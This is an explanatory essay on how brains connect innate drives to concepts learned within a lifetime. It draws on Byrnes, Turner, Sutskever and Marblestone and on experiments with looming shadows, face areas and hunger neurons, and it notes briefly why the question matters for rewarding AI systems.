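# How brains attach innate drives to concepts learned within a lifetime

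## The question and the terms it needs

People and other animals are born with some motivations, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. But people also come to want or dread many things that no gene could describe, such as a diploma, a pay rise or a good reputation among colleagues. A few neuroscientists and AI researchers have asked how a brain attaches its innate motivations to concepts it learns after birth.

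Steven Byrnes poses the question with an everyday example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). An acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it hurts. To notice the insult, you need to know the language, some politics, and your history with Rita, and to sense what people imply. You learned all of this. Someone who didn't know the language would hear the same sounds and feel nothing, and the next insult may share no sound or gesture with this one. Yet being hurt by an insult does not seem to be something you were taught.

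Byrnes argues that the wish to be liked and admired is innate. Young children crave respect even when it gains them nothing, and adults do too. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. The wish seems to occur in every culture, but its strength varies considerably from person to person, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. This variation fits an innate drive, because sensitivity to pain varies in a similar way, whereas a trick that everyone learns because it works, such as scratching an itch with the fingernails, hardly varies at all.

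These everyday observations do not settle whether a drive for approval is innate. A child depends on the goodwill of adults from the first day, so admiration could come to feel good through long association with food and comfort, and could keep feeling good after it stopped being useful. But even that explanation relies on something innate, though simpler than a drive for approval. Either way, the brain must somehow connect a sentence about politics to something innate.

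### Terms

An *innate drive* is a motivation whose trigger and effect come from genes. Hunger is an example. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, that respond when the body is short of food. These neurons produce the sensation of hunger and make food rewarding. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. *Primary reward* is reward that innate circuits produce without prior learning, for instance when a hungry animal eats.

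*Value* is the learned estimate of how much reward a situation or a thought leads to. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used chess as an example in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). A player who loses a piece knows that the last move was bad without finishing the game.

A *world model* is everything a brain has learned about how things are and what follows from what. A *learned concept* is a pattern in that model representing something, such as "my boss", "money" or "Rita". Physically, it would be some pattern of firing neurons, and it has no label showing what it stands for.

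The wish to get out of debt shows why these terms should be kept separate. Debt is a learned concept. The wish to be rid of it is not an innate drive, though according to Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2022) it arises from innate drives acting together with learned content. Ordinary words for drives can mislead. An "altruism drive", if there is one, is a circuit that makes some kinds of helping attractive, not the dictionary concept of altruism. Byrnes does not expect innate circuits to match English words neatly.

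### What corrects the learner

Three kinds of learning come up again and again in this subject. They differ in the feedback that corrects the learner.

In *predictive learning*, a system predicts its next input and learns from the error, so nobody has to grade its predictions. For example, a listener's brain predicts the next word in a sentence, and any mismatch with the actual word adjusts the connections that produced the prediction. Byrnes thinks the cortex builds its world model this way, by learning patterns in sensory input and then patterns among those patterns.

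In *supervised learning*, a separate signal supplies the right answer for one particular output. Suppose a circuit predicts whether the body is about to flinch. A moment later the body either flinches or doesn't, which shows what the circuit's output should have been. Byrnes calls this kind of signal "ground truth in hindsight".

*Reinforcement learning* is learning from only a score. When a child tells a joke, the score is whether people laugh. Laughter shows that the joke went well, but not which words made it work. Learning is slow if the score comes only at the end of a long effort. A learned value helps because it can stand in for the score along the way.

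A brain that learned only by prediction could understand Rita's contempt perfectly and not care about it, so something else has to make it matter. Supervised or reinforcement learning could teach the brain to be hurt, but both need a signal from outside the learner, either a correct answer or a score. Some circuit must supply that signal at the right moment, when the only evidence of an insult is a pattern in the world model.

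### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by where learned content is stored and where those signals come from. His *learning subsystem* includes the cortex (the folded outer sheet, in which he includes the hippocampus), the striatum beneath it, the amygdala and the cerebellum. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022) puts this at more than 90 per cent of human brain volume. He proposes that all of it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. He compares this with memory, which is useful but holds nothing until something has happened. The claim is weaker than that of a blank slate, because genes still set the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast different parts learn.

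The *steering subsystem* is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes likens its contents to "business logic", the part of a program that sets rules for specific cases, as tax software does when it attaches an extra form for one state. For example, one rule produces goosebumps in the cold, and another triggers the muscle contractions and hormone release needed for vomiting. These circuits work from birth. The subsystem gets its name because it also sends the learning subsystem the rewards and other signals that train it. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel skills and a human's learns human ones.

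Steering circuits can change with experience, but only in a few adjustable quantities. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. A running tally like that is much simpler than a world model. Nothing in the steering subsystem represents debt, popularity or soy sauce, so any account of how these things come to motivate people must include how information about them reaches the innate circuits.

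Byrnes admits that his picture resembles the "triune brain", an older model with a bad reputation that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. That model had three layers, each newer than the one below: a reptilian core made of brainstem and basal ganglia, a limbic system around it that included the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus, and the neocortex on top. Its evolutionary story is false, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers half a billion years ago. Byrnes instead divides the brain by whether a circuit has to learn its content. Both of his subsystems are ancient, and even fruit flies seem to have a version of each. He also groups the hypothalamus with the brainstem, while the striatum, a large part of the basal ganglia, goes with the cortex.

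The innate drives of the steering subsystem include noble ones as well as animal urges. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) adopts the same division and places compassion, social bonding and curiosity among these drives, along with thirst and itch.

Byrnes presents all of this as a hypothesis. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely ally, and expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. His confidence comes mostly from how many facts he has managed to explain by assuming the hypothesis is true. He reasons that a false assumption should have led him into dead ends, and this one has not. This is some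 evidence for the hypothesis, but Byrnes himself is judging whether the explanations are good.

Cell types offer evidence that does not depend on his judgement. Chen and Macosko review recent atlases that sort the neurons of the whole mouse brain by gene activity. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum repeat largely the same cell types many times. The hypothalamus and brainstem hold a far greater variety, most of it particular to one small area. We would expect this pattern if genes specified the steering subsystem in detail and elsewhere built only a reusable learning machine. The pattern is not proof, because a list of cell types leaves out most of the wiring between cells, which could hold innate content. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept, so their endorsement of the division is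 not independent.

The puzzle about Rita would remain even if the hypothesis were partly wrong and evolution did place some ready-made concepts in the cortex. Those concepts would have to be old ones, such as faces or snakes. They could not include political parties, which are too recent, or Rita, who is one particular woman.

### Who raised the question

Byrnes published the first version of his chapters in early 2022, in an online series on the safety of future brain-like AI. He described the difficulty as a kind of "symbol grounding problem", a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had asked how the symbols in a thinking system connect to things in the world. Byrnes's version, the *grounding problem* for short, is the question of how innate circuits can respond to the right learned concepts when those concepts carry no labels. He conceded that perhaps they cannot, in which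 case the learning-from-scratch picture is wrong.

Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, built on this in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022). Turner argues that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death, because the concept of death probably does not form at a predictable place in the brain.

Sutskever raised much the same puzzle in the interview that Patel released on 25 November 2025. Patel had wondered whether human emotions are a success story for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He suggested that the brainstem issues a directive to mate with somebody successful, and the cortex works out what success means in the modern world. Sutskever answered that he found it mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires. He said a desire for food that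 smells good is easy to understand, because smell is a chemical and genes could specify how to connect the smell sensor to dopamine neurons, cells that help to signal reward. But people also care about their social standing, and there is no sensor for that. The brain has to combine many pieces of information to understand a social situation, and evolution somehow made people care about the result of that large computation. Sutskever said he was "unaware of a good hypothesis for how it's done."

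Sutskever raised and rejected the idea that genes might pick out a location in the brain and make us care about activity there. The idea draws on the fact that brain regions sit in much the same place from person to person. Patel pointed out that in people born blind, another sense takes over the visual part of the cortex, and he doubted that they lose any social desires as a result. Sutskever thought there was stronger evidence against the idea in children who have had half of the brain surgically removed. All the usual regions end up in the remaining half, so their location cannot be fixed.

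Sutskever was puzzled partly because he believed that sophisticated social desires evolved recently, which would mean they were easy to evolve. He gave no dates, and the innate part of these desires may be much older than their modern expression. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as others control aggression.

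Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, took up Sutskever's question on the same podcast in December 2025. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone* (2025), he imagined feeling ashamed because the AI researcher Yann LeCun was listening and heard him garble one of LeCun's theories. Neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when the brain's innate drives evolved. Marblestone credited Byrnes with the idea that some brain circuits learn to predict innate reactions, and that the concepts that help them predict become linked to those reactions. He called this very speculative, and in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* he described the theory as "far from validated in its details". The essay also pointed to a forerunner from 2012, in which Ullman, Harari and Dorfman modelled how an infant might learn to recognise hands from a simple innate cue,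 the sight of one thing setting another in motion.

### Why AI researchers care

Anyone who trains an AI system by reinforcement has to decide what to reward before knowing what concepts the system will form. A developer might want the system to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, but that aim is a concept, and if the system learns it, it will be somewhere among many unlabelled learned numbers. Byrnes sees the same obstacle in evolution, which had no way to mark the concept "have lots of biological descendants" as good. The parallel is looser for today's language models. Chen and Macosko describe how developers train the network first and then adjust it with a reward model derived from human judgements, so many of the concepts exist before that feedback begins, even if the developers did not choose their form. Researchers also disagree about whether the human case is encouraging. Patel offered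 it as a possible success, while Chen and Macosko emphasise refined sugar and social media, which satisfy innate drives without meeting the needs behind them.

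## Can genes wire a drive directly to a learned concept?

Sutskever wondered whether genes might specify a location in the brain and make people care about the activity there. Three years earlier, Turner had argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that such a mechanism could not work for most of what people value.

### Turner's argument

Turner begins with the task of building an AI that values trees. Before training starts, its makers can't write a program that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are, because they don't know where or how it will store the concept. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle in the brain. In numbered steps, with death as the example, the argument is:

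1. A person's concept of death is a pattern in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out random and gets its content by learning.
2. Genes therefore don't determine where the concept forms or which pattern of firing stands for it. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. A hardwired circuit can respond to the concept only if it connects to the right place and reacts to the right pattern.
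4. So genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise.
5. Signals from the senses do arrive at fixed places, so genes can build circuits on those. For example, they could connect a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, and have it trigger reward.

Turner applies this to thoughts about power, family, status, cheating on a partner and being scammed. He also applies it to biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing a bad project because of the time or money already spent on it. He used to assume that genes could detect when he was thinking about helping a friend and reward him for it. He now thinks genes supply only simpler machinery, such as reward circuits and learning rules, and that values and biases develop from it as a person learns.

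Turner denies only that genes can specify a dedicated detector for a learned concept. Genes help shape the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, just as a training program shapes everything in a trained network, but the programmer still can't tell when the network is representing trees. The partial heritability of values therefore doesn't refute him.

He concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

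- The obstacle can be overcome in AI, and evolution overcame it in the brain.
- Evolution overcame it in some way that AI developers cannot copy.
- Genes cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner argues for the last of these. More than one could hold, since genes might reach a few concepts and miss the rest.

He first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether you are thinking about other people. After talking with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of a dispute from the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had called chicks' pecking innate, and Daniel Lehrman replied that it develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman's point is a good reason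 to be wary of the word "innate", but it has little bearing on whether a circuit could find a concept in the cortex.

### Does the cortex start without content?

The argument is simplest if the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes proposes. Turner notes that his conclusion would follow from this but doesn't require it. The conclusion depends on how much of the cortex the genes lay out in advance, and in how much detail.

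If one part of the cortex can do another part's job, the cortex looks like a general learning machine. In one experiment, researchers redirected the developing visual pathway of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. The ferrets later responded to light as something they saw. But they saw less well than normal ferrets, according to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*. Hearing cortex can evidently learn to process visual input, though perhaps not as well as visual cortex can.

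Sutskever relied on the example of children who had lost half of the brain. Surgeons remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and patients regain a remarkable amount of function, especially if the damage came early. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* lists limits to this recovery. Patients stay blind in the half of the visual field opposite the missing hemisphere, and they become less sensitive to touch, pain and temperature. The remaining hemisphere also had many of the usual areas before the operation, so a preserved ability doesn't necessarily show that any piece of cortex changed its function.

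Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille by touch. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports the same effect in sighted adults who learned Braille. The active regions included a patch that normally recognises written words, and disrupting that patch with magnetic pulses made the readers less accurate. Visual cortex can therefore work with touch, but the patch was still recognising words, now through a different sense. Genes can't have assigned it this function, because writing is too recent.

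In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) doubt that cortex takes on new functions after blindness, deafness, amputation or stroke. They reexamined many of the classic studies and found problems with both the methods and the reasoning. They blame the mistaken belief in reorganisation partly on how researchers map the cortex.

Better evidence for learning comes from monkeys that grew up without seeing a face. Adult macaques have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces, in much the same places in every animal. For *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017), Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues scanned macaques from one month of age to two years. Some organisation was present at one month, but the face patches emerged over the first year. Some of the same researchers also raised macaques for a year with carers who wore masks, behind dividers that hid the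 other monkeys. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that these animals had no face patches. They did have patches in the usual places for hands, bodies and scenes, which they had seen. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally raised animals.

People blind from birth have never seen a face either, but the result for them is different. Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, scanned blind people while they handled 3D-printed objects. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that the 15 blind participants felt faces, hands, chairs and mazes, and that the fusiform face area, a small region near the base of the skull, responded more to the faces than to the other objects. The area was in the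 same location as in sighted people and responded about as strongly as theirs did when they handled the objects.

The researchers also measured how activity in this area rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. From that pattern, a computer model could predict where the face response would be. A model trained on sighted people worked for blind people, and vice versa. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi later trained blind adults to recognise faces by sound and found a preference for faces in the same part of the brain (*Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, 2022).

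These findings weaken one of Turner's supporting arguments. He considered whether the concept of a person always forms in the same position relative to other areas, so that a circuit could locate it there. He rejected this for much the same reason Patel later did, believing that people born blind have dramatically different functional areas. But blind people seem to have at least the face area in the usual place.

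Infants have had less time to learn about faces than the blind participants, who had a lifetime to learn about them by touch. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports brain scans of babies watching videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The study got usable data from 65 infants, but its tests of particular regions used only 33. Even in the youngest group, aged two to five months, three brain regions, including the approximate location of the fusiform face area, responded more to faces than to the other categories.

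But two months may be plenty of time to learn. Kosakowski and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which three-hour-old babies looked longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's, but only if she had spoken to them. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, which recorded brain activity from the scalp, found no reliable responses to faces until four to six months, or to limbs and places until around six to eight months. It concluded that infants learn these categories.

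These findings would be consistent if genes laid out the long-range connections that determine where in the brain a category is represented, while experience determined whether the category forms. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for this, because he already attributes large-scale wiring to genes. Most of Turner's argument would also still hold. An area for faces is much less specific than a concept of Rita, and nothing in these studies suggests that genes could determine which cells will represent her, let alone her contempt.

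The medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, comes closer to being a fixed location for processing social information. In adults, part of it responds to faces differently depending on how attractive or morally good they seem, and it responds to stories about people. Kosakowski and colleagues found that it already responded more to faces than to other things in their youngest group of infants, but they could not rule out that this response was purely visual. A circuit connected to this region might detect that something social was happening, but it would still need a way to tell an insult from a compliment.

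The size of the genome also sets a limit, though the available estimate is crude. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay criticising Turner's wider theory of values, compares roughly 25,000 genes with roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is about four billion synapses per gene, so genes can't specify each connection separately. But a single rule can produce millions of similar connections, and a detector for one concept might need only a few. The count is a reason to doubt that the cortex comes filled with innate knowledge, although it doesn't rule out an innate circuit for one concept.

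### Finding a concept without knowing its place

Turner accepts that checking a fixed location is only one way to detect a concept. A commenter on his essay proposed identifying the concept by examples instead. For instance, genes could store a few compressed images of trees. Once the brain had learned about the world, a circuit could run through those images and connect itself to whichever neuron responded most strongly.

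The commenter thought something like this could work for death, but did not believe brains literally do it with pictures of trees. Death follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves its victims unable to do anything. These clues would only have to fit death better than they fit any other concept the person has. Cultural differences would not matter much, since even people who believe in ghosts know that a dead lion can't attack them.

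Turner replied that this was possible but unlikely, because schemes of this sort tend to sound plausible and then fail when someone tries them. Many of the clues are also concepts themselves, which genes would first have to find. Another commenter pointed out that children often have to be told that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. If the aversion were innate, it should appear as soon as a child grasps the concept. Adults may fear death simply because they would lose everything else they value. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require a detector for death.

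### The objection from bodily signals

In a review printed beneath Turner's essay, the reviewer argues that the essay has confused many readers by treating the cortex as something that genes had to connect to motivation once it existed. Evolution had built a great deal of control circuitry before there was a cortex. Another commenter noted that even organisms without neurons find food and avoid danger, so the machinery for pursuing such goals is older than any brain.

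According to the reviewer, when the cortex evolved, it received signals from this older machinery through *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal state. The cortex learns partly by predicting its inputs, including these bodily signals. A concept that helps to predict alarm would therefore be linked to alarm from the time it forms, and no circuit would have to search the cortex for it later. As a test, the reviewer suggests thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon. The thought alone can stir the body's old fear responses.

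Turner agreed that the older circuitry existed and that discussing it would have strengthened his essay. But he asked whether anyone knows that the cortex and the old circuits are connected in this way. He expected that some of this happens, but knew of no evidence that would justify confidence that genes have meaningful access to abstract concepts.

The thought of an armed stranger shows that a concept can set off an old circuit in an adult, but not how the two became connected. Even if the reviewer is right about that, no gene specifies a weapon-detecting circuit. The old fear circuit responds to a learned prediction of fear, and the concept of a weapon happens to help make that prediction. The objection therefore describes an indirect route that Turner's narrow claim leaves open, rather than refuting the claim. If that route works, genes influence what people care about much more than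 his title suggests.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "direct". One commenter complained that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification. A second commenter suggested setting the mechanism aside and looking for a gene whose only noticeable effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would show that genes can control something as specific as that concept, however indirectly. But the second commenter admitted it would be hard to verify that the gene had no other effects.

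The indirect route also needs an innate signal that occurs at the right times. Such a signal is easy to imagine for weapons, because injuries hurt and loud bangs startle, but harder to imagine for being cheated. When another commenter suggested that genes might use rough stand-ins for such concepts, Turner asked what stand-in could track cheating reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheaters. He considered bodily anger and found it implausible. Rita's remark raises the same difficulty. Her contempt could hurt by this route only if some innate circuit had reacted to earlier slights before the listener understood them, perhaps by responding to a harsh voice or an angry face.

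## What the brainstem and hypothalamus recognise without learning

An *innate detector* is a circuit that recognises a simple sensory or bodily pattern without having learned it. If a harsh voice upsets a baby who understands no words, the baby probably has an innate detector for it. The circuit combines signals from the senses or the body in a way that genes determine. When the result is strong enough, the circuit produces an *innate signal*, such as arousal, disgust or reward, and sometimes also starts a movement.

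These circuits need their own access to the senses, as Byrnes explains in *Two subsystems*. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent a dark blob growing overhead, which often means a swooping bird. But genes can't wire that learned pattern to the circuits for running away, for the reasons Turner gave. So the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a structure in the upper part of the brainstem. Taste and smell also have two systems each. In his book *Accidental Mind*, David Linden treats this duplication as clumsy design that resulted from evolution working without foresight, but Byrnes thinks an engineer would do the same on purpose. A learning system can pick up the smell of one particular tree, which genes couldn't specify in advance, while an innate circuit can work from birth, which matters when a single mistake would be fatal.

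### A shadow overhead

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. After ten minutes under plain grey, a black disc appeared directly above the animal. It grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the visual field in 250 milliseconds, then stayed at that size for another 250. The sequence ran 15 times. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three began to run within 250 milliseconds of the disc appearing, before it had reached full size.

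The researchers then changed the display to find out what the mice were reacting to. No mouse fled within a second from a white disc that grew in the same way, a disc that darkened without growing, or a bright disc that shrank so that its dark edges moved inwards. A growing black disc on a screen below the floor had no effect. The mice fled within a second when the disc grew at 35 degrees per second, but they took longer to flee when it grew ten times faster and didn't flee quickly when it grew ten times slower. A patterned background around the disc also made quick escapes rarer.

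In the comparison of discs, the mice always saw the black growing disc last. If they had been getting used to the screen, they would have reacted least to that disc, so the order can't explain the result. The experiments used 40 mice, ten for each set of tests.

The mice reacted the first time they saw the disc, which is the main reason for calling the response innate. But they were 8 to 12 weeks old and had been using their eyes for most of that time. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested mice as young as 16 days, whose eyes had opened only a few days earlier. Eleven of the 12 mice at that age never escaped to the shelter, though several froze or suddenly sped up as the disc grew, so they had evidently noticed it. Mice escaped in 18 per cent of trials at 21 days old, 66 per cent at 28 days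 and roughly half at later ages.

Narushima and colleagues also kept some mice in the dark from day 21 to day 28. These mice escaped in only 22 per cent of trials, compared with 54 per cent for mice that had spent the week in a similar box with normal lighting. They froze more often, in 30 per cent of trials compared with 7.5 per cent. Testing them with the disc at 28 days raised their escape rate a week later, so experience affects how a mouse responds to a looming shadow. The experiment doesn't show whether a mouse could detect the shadow without ever having seen anything, because these mice had already been using their eyes for about a week when the darkness began.

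Housing seems to matter as well. Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study. The Harvard mice always fled, while some of the Caltech mice froze. The researchers suspected that living conditions had affected the animals' internal state. A later experiment, *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, tested 58 male mice that had never seen the display and also found two patterns. Some mice ran and then froze, and others froze at once.

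### Where the brain detects the shadow

Part of the calculation that detects looming objects happens in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a type of retinal cell in mice that responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of motion. These cells send signals to two other types of cell, which carry signals out of the eye.

The superior colliculus is the usual candidate for the next stage. According to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear*, overhead shadows activate it, stimulating it electrically or chemically produces defensive behaviour, and damaging it impairs the reaction to an approaching threat. But these results would be much the same if the superior colliculus merely passed on a pattern that other cells had recognised.

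In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says that some or all of the calculation might instead take place in a neighbouring structure such as the parabigeminal nucleus. He also warns against trusting every paper on the subject, because he has found fault with some of the methods. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes two research groups that traced freezing to different routes from the superior colliculus to the amygdala, one through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the other through the parabigeminal nucleus.

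The visual cortex is also involved. The same review describes an experiment in which mice stopped moving when a light flashed, and did so less when the researchers silenced certain cells in the visual cortex. The looming detector could still be innate despite this influence. Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014), in *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses*, found that the cortex affected how strongly the superior colliculus responded to looming, but not which patterns it responded to.

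A mouse must still decide whether the threat signal is strong enough to warrant running. Researchers at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London found that cells in the deep layers of the superior colliculus become more active as a threat becomes more conspicuous. These cells connect to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area whose cells become active only when the mouse escapes. The connection is weak and unreliable, so it acts as a threshold that a faint threat signal is usually too weak to cross.

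That threshold differs between species. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, showed two closely related species of deer mice the same looming display. The species from dense vegetation mostly ran, while the species from open fields briefly froze. Stimulating the periaqueductal grey made the first species speed up, but not the second. Suppressing activity there made the first species take as long to start running as the second. This is good evidence for Byrnes's view that the brainstem holds species-specific rules, because it traces a difference in behaviour to one brainstem area rather than to the eyes.

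### Faces and members of the same species

Byrnes thinks that nearly all animals have innate detectors for members of their own species (conspecifics), because nearly all have innate ways of treating them, such as mating, fighting rivals and caring for young. In people, the detectors would respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and in mice smell would matter as well. He proposes that the detectors all switch on one signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.

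Nobody has identified such a flag. Byrnes guesses that it lies in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, where many small groups of cells take part in social behaviour. He suggests first finding one of the detectors, such as the one for faces, and then testing each place it sends signals to.

The human evidence comes mostly from newborns. Byrnes cites a 1991 paper by John Morton and Mark Johnson for the idea that the brainstem forces a newborn's attention onto faces. Morton and Johnson proposed that an innate mechanism containing only the rough layout of a face guides the baby's gaze, and that a separate system learns about faces from what the baby looks at. They drew on work with newly hatched chicks, which tend to approach hen-like objects before imprinting has taught them to follow a particular one.

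This proposal would explain why babies learn about faces so quickly. It also fits the finding that the macaques raised without seeing faces developed no face patches, since an innate pull towards faces is no use when there are none to look at. But newborns' preference for looking at faces can't show which part of the brain produces it. Babies also start seeing faces within minutes of birth, so even a very early preference might be partly learned.

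### Hunger and the sight of food

Some innate detectors monitor the body. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, named after a protein they make, respond to a lack of food. Hormones such as ghrelin help to activate them. Researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat voraciously by switching these neurons on, or make a mouse stop eating by silencing or destroying them.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded from these neurons in freely moving mice. They made the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the light through an optical fibre. An injection of ghrelin raised the brightness by about 71 per cent within five minutes, while salt solution had almost no effect.

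Chen and colleagues kept ten mice without food overnight and then gave them a pellet of ordinary chow. The neurons' brightness fell by about 37 per cent, and 96 per cent of that fall happened before the first bite. Researchers had expected the neurons to quieten gradually as a meal replenished the body. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect, and chow had none in mice that had been eating freely.

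The quality of the food and the chance of getting it also made a difference:

| What the mouse encountered | Change in brightness of AgRP neurons |
|---|---|
| Peanut butter, hungry mouse | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter, well-fed mouse | −24% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter that a hungry mouse could see and smell but not eat | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter that a hungry mouse could only smell | −12% after 1 minute, back to normal within 8 minutes |

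When the researchers took the chow away after two minutes, the neurons' activity rose again, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen. These percentages measure light rather than the rate at which cells fire. The fibre also collects light from many cells at once, so a minority of the neurons could have responded in the opposite way.

The mice responded to chow in their first test, but they would have eaten it before and could have learned what it looked and smelled like, so the response doesn't establish that the hypothalamus has an innate detector for food. Chocolate was a better test because these mice had never had it. Their AgRP neurons responded to it at the first encounter, and the response became faster with repeated tests. Its time constant, a measure of how quickly a response develops, fell from 40 seconds in the first test to 17 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues thought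 learning was involved and suggested that the neurons receive something like a "food memory".

These neurons probably combine an innate response to an energy shortage with learned information about nearby food. This matters for the grounding problem because it suggests that learned information can affect a hypothalamic circuit within seconds. It does not explain how the connection forms.

The finding left it unclear how neurons that go quiet before a meal could drive a mouse to eat. Chen and colleagues suggested that if AgRP activity is unpleasant and returns when a mouse finds food but doesn't eat it, the mouse might learn to eat what it finds. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* favours a chemical explanation, in which the neurons release a substance called NPY whose effect outlasts their activity. Either way, the sight of food quietens the neurons only for a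 while. According to *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, keeping them quiet for tens of minutes requires feedback from the gut after eating, which lets the body check whether the apparent food contained anything useful.

### Do many cell types mean many innate rules?

AgRP neurons are intermingled with POMC neurons, which become active when the body has plenty of energy and reduce eating. Location can't distinguish the two types, but genes can make them produce different proteins, respond differently to hormones and have opposite effects on eating. A region that contains many specific rules might therefore need many types of cell.

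This would fit the great variety of cell types that atlases of the mouse brain show in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone cites one of these atlases, published in 2023 by Fei Chen and colleagues, as a sign that much of evolution's innovation happened in these regions.

The atlases only partly support this view. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, heart rate and body temperature, which might require many types of cell even if neither region contained a detector for faces or spiders. The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide them. And cell types don't match rules one to one, since a rule might need several types, some of them shared with other rules.

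Experiments on particular cells show what those cells do, which is more informative than an atlas showing only that many kinds are left to investigate. Researchers can switch AgRP neurons on and off and watch a mouse eat or starve. Marblestone also mentions work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolated mice seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that help to control mating. These results come from mice, and researchers cannot run most of these experiments on people.

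### How innate detectors go wrong

If people have an innate detector for venomous spiders, Byrnes expects it to respond to a fairly simple pattern of shape and movement. It would therefore also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders. These would be *false positives*, responses that occur when the thing the detector evolved to detect is absent. It would probably also miss a venomous spider that looked odd and sat still, which would be a *false negative*.

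The looming experiments depend on false positives, because the mouse runs from a picture rather than a bird. They also suggest that a mouse might not escape quickly from a real predator that looked pale against the sky or approached slowly. Direction also matters. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled from an overhead disc in 42 of 56 trials, or 75 per cent. They fled from a disc on a side screen in 36 of 68 trials, or 53 per cent, and took about four times as long to react. But an attacker on the ground may call for a different response, so a mouse that doesn't run from the side screen may still have noticed the disc.

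Lowering the threshold makes a mouse less likely to miss a hawk but more likely to run from nothing. Evolution should favour the less harmful error. Suppose that failing to run from a hawk is 1,000 times as bad for a mouse as running for no reason. Then it should run whenever the chance of a hawk is more than 1 in 1,001. A detector can therefore be wrong nearly every time it responds and still benefit the animal. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre suggests that the threshold might be too low in people with post-traumatic stress or generalised anxiety, who may feel threatened when there is only a memory or thought of danger.

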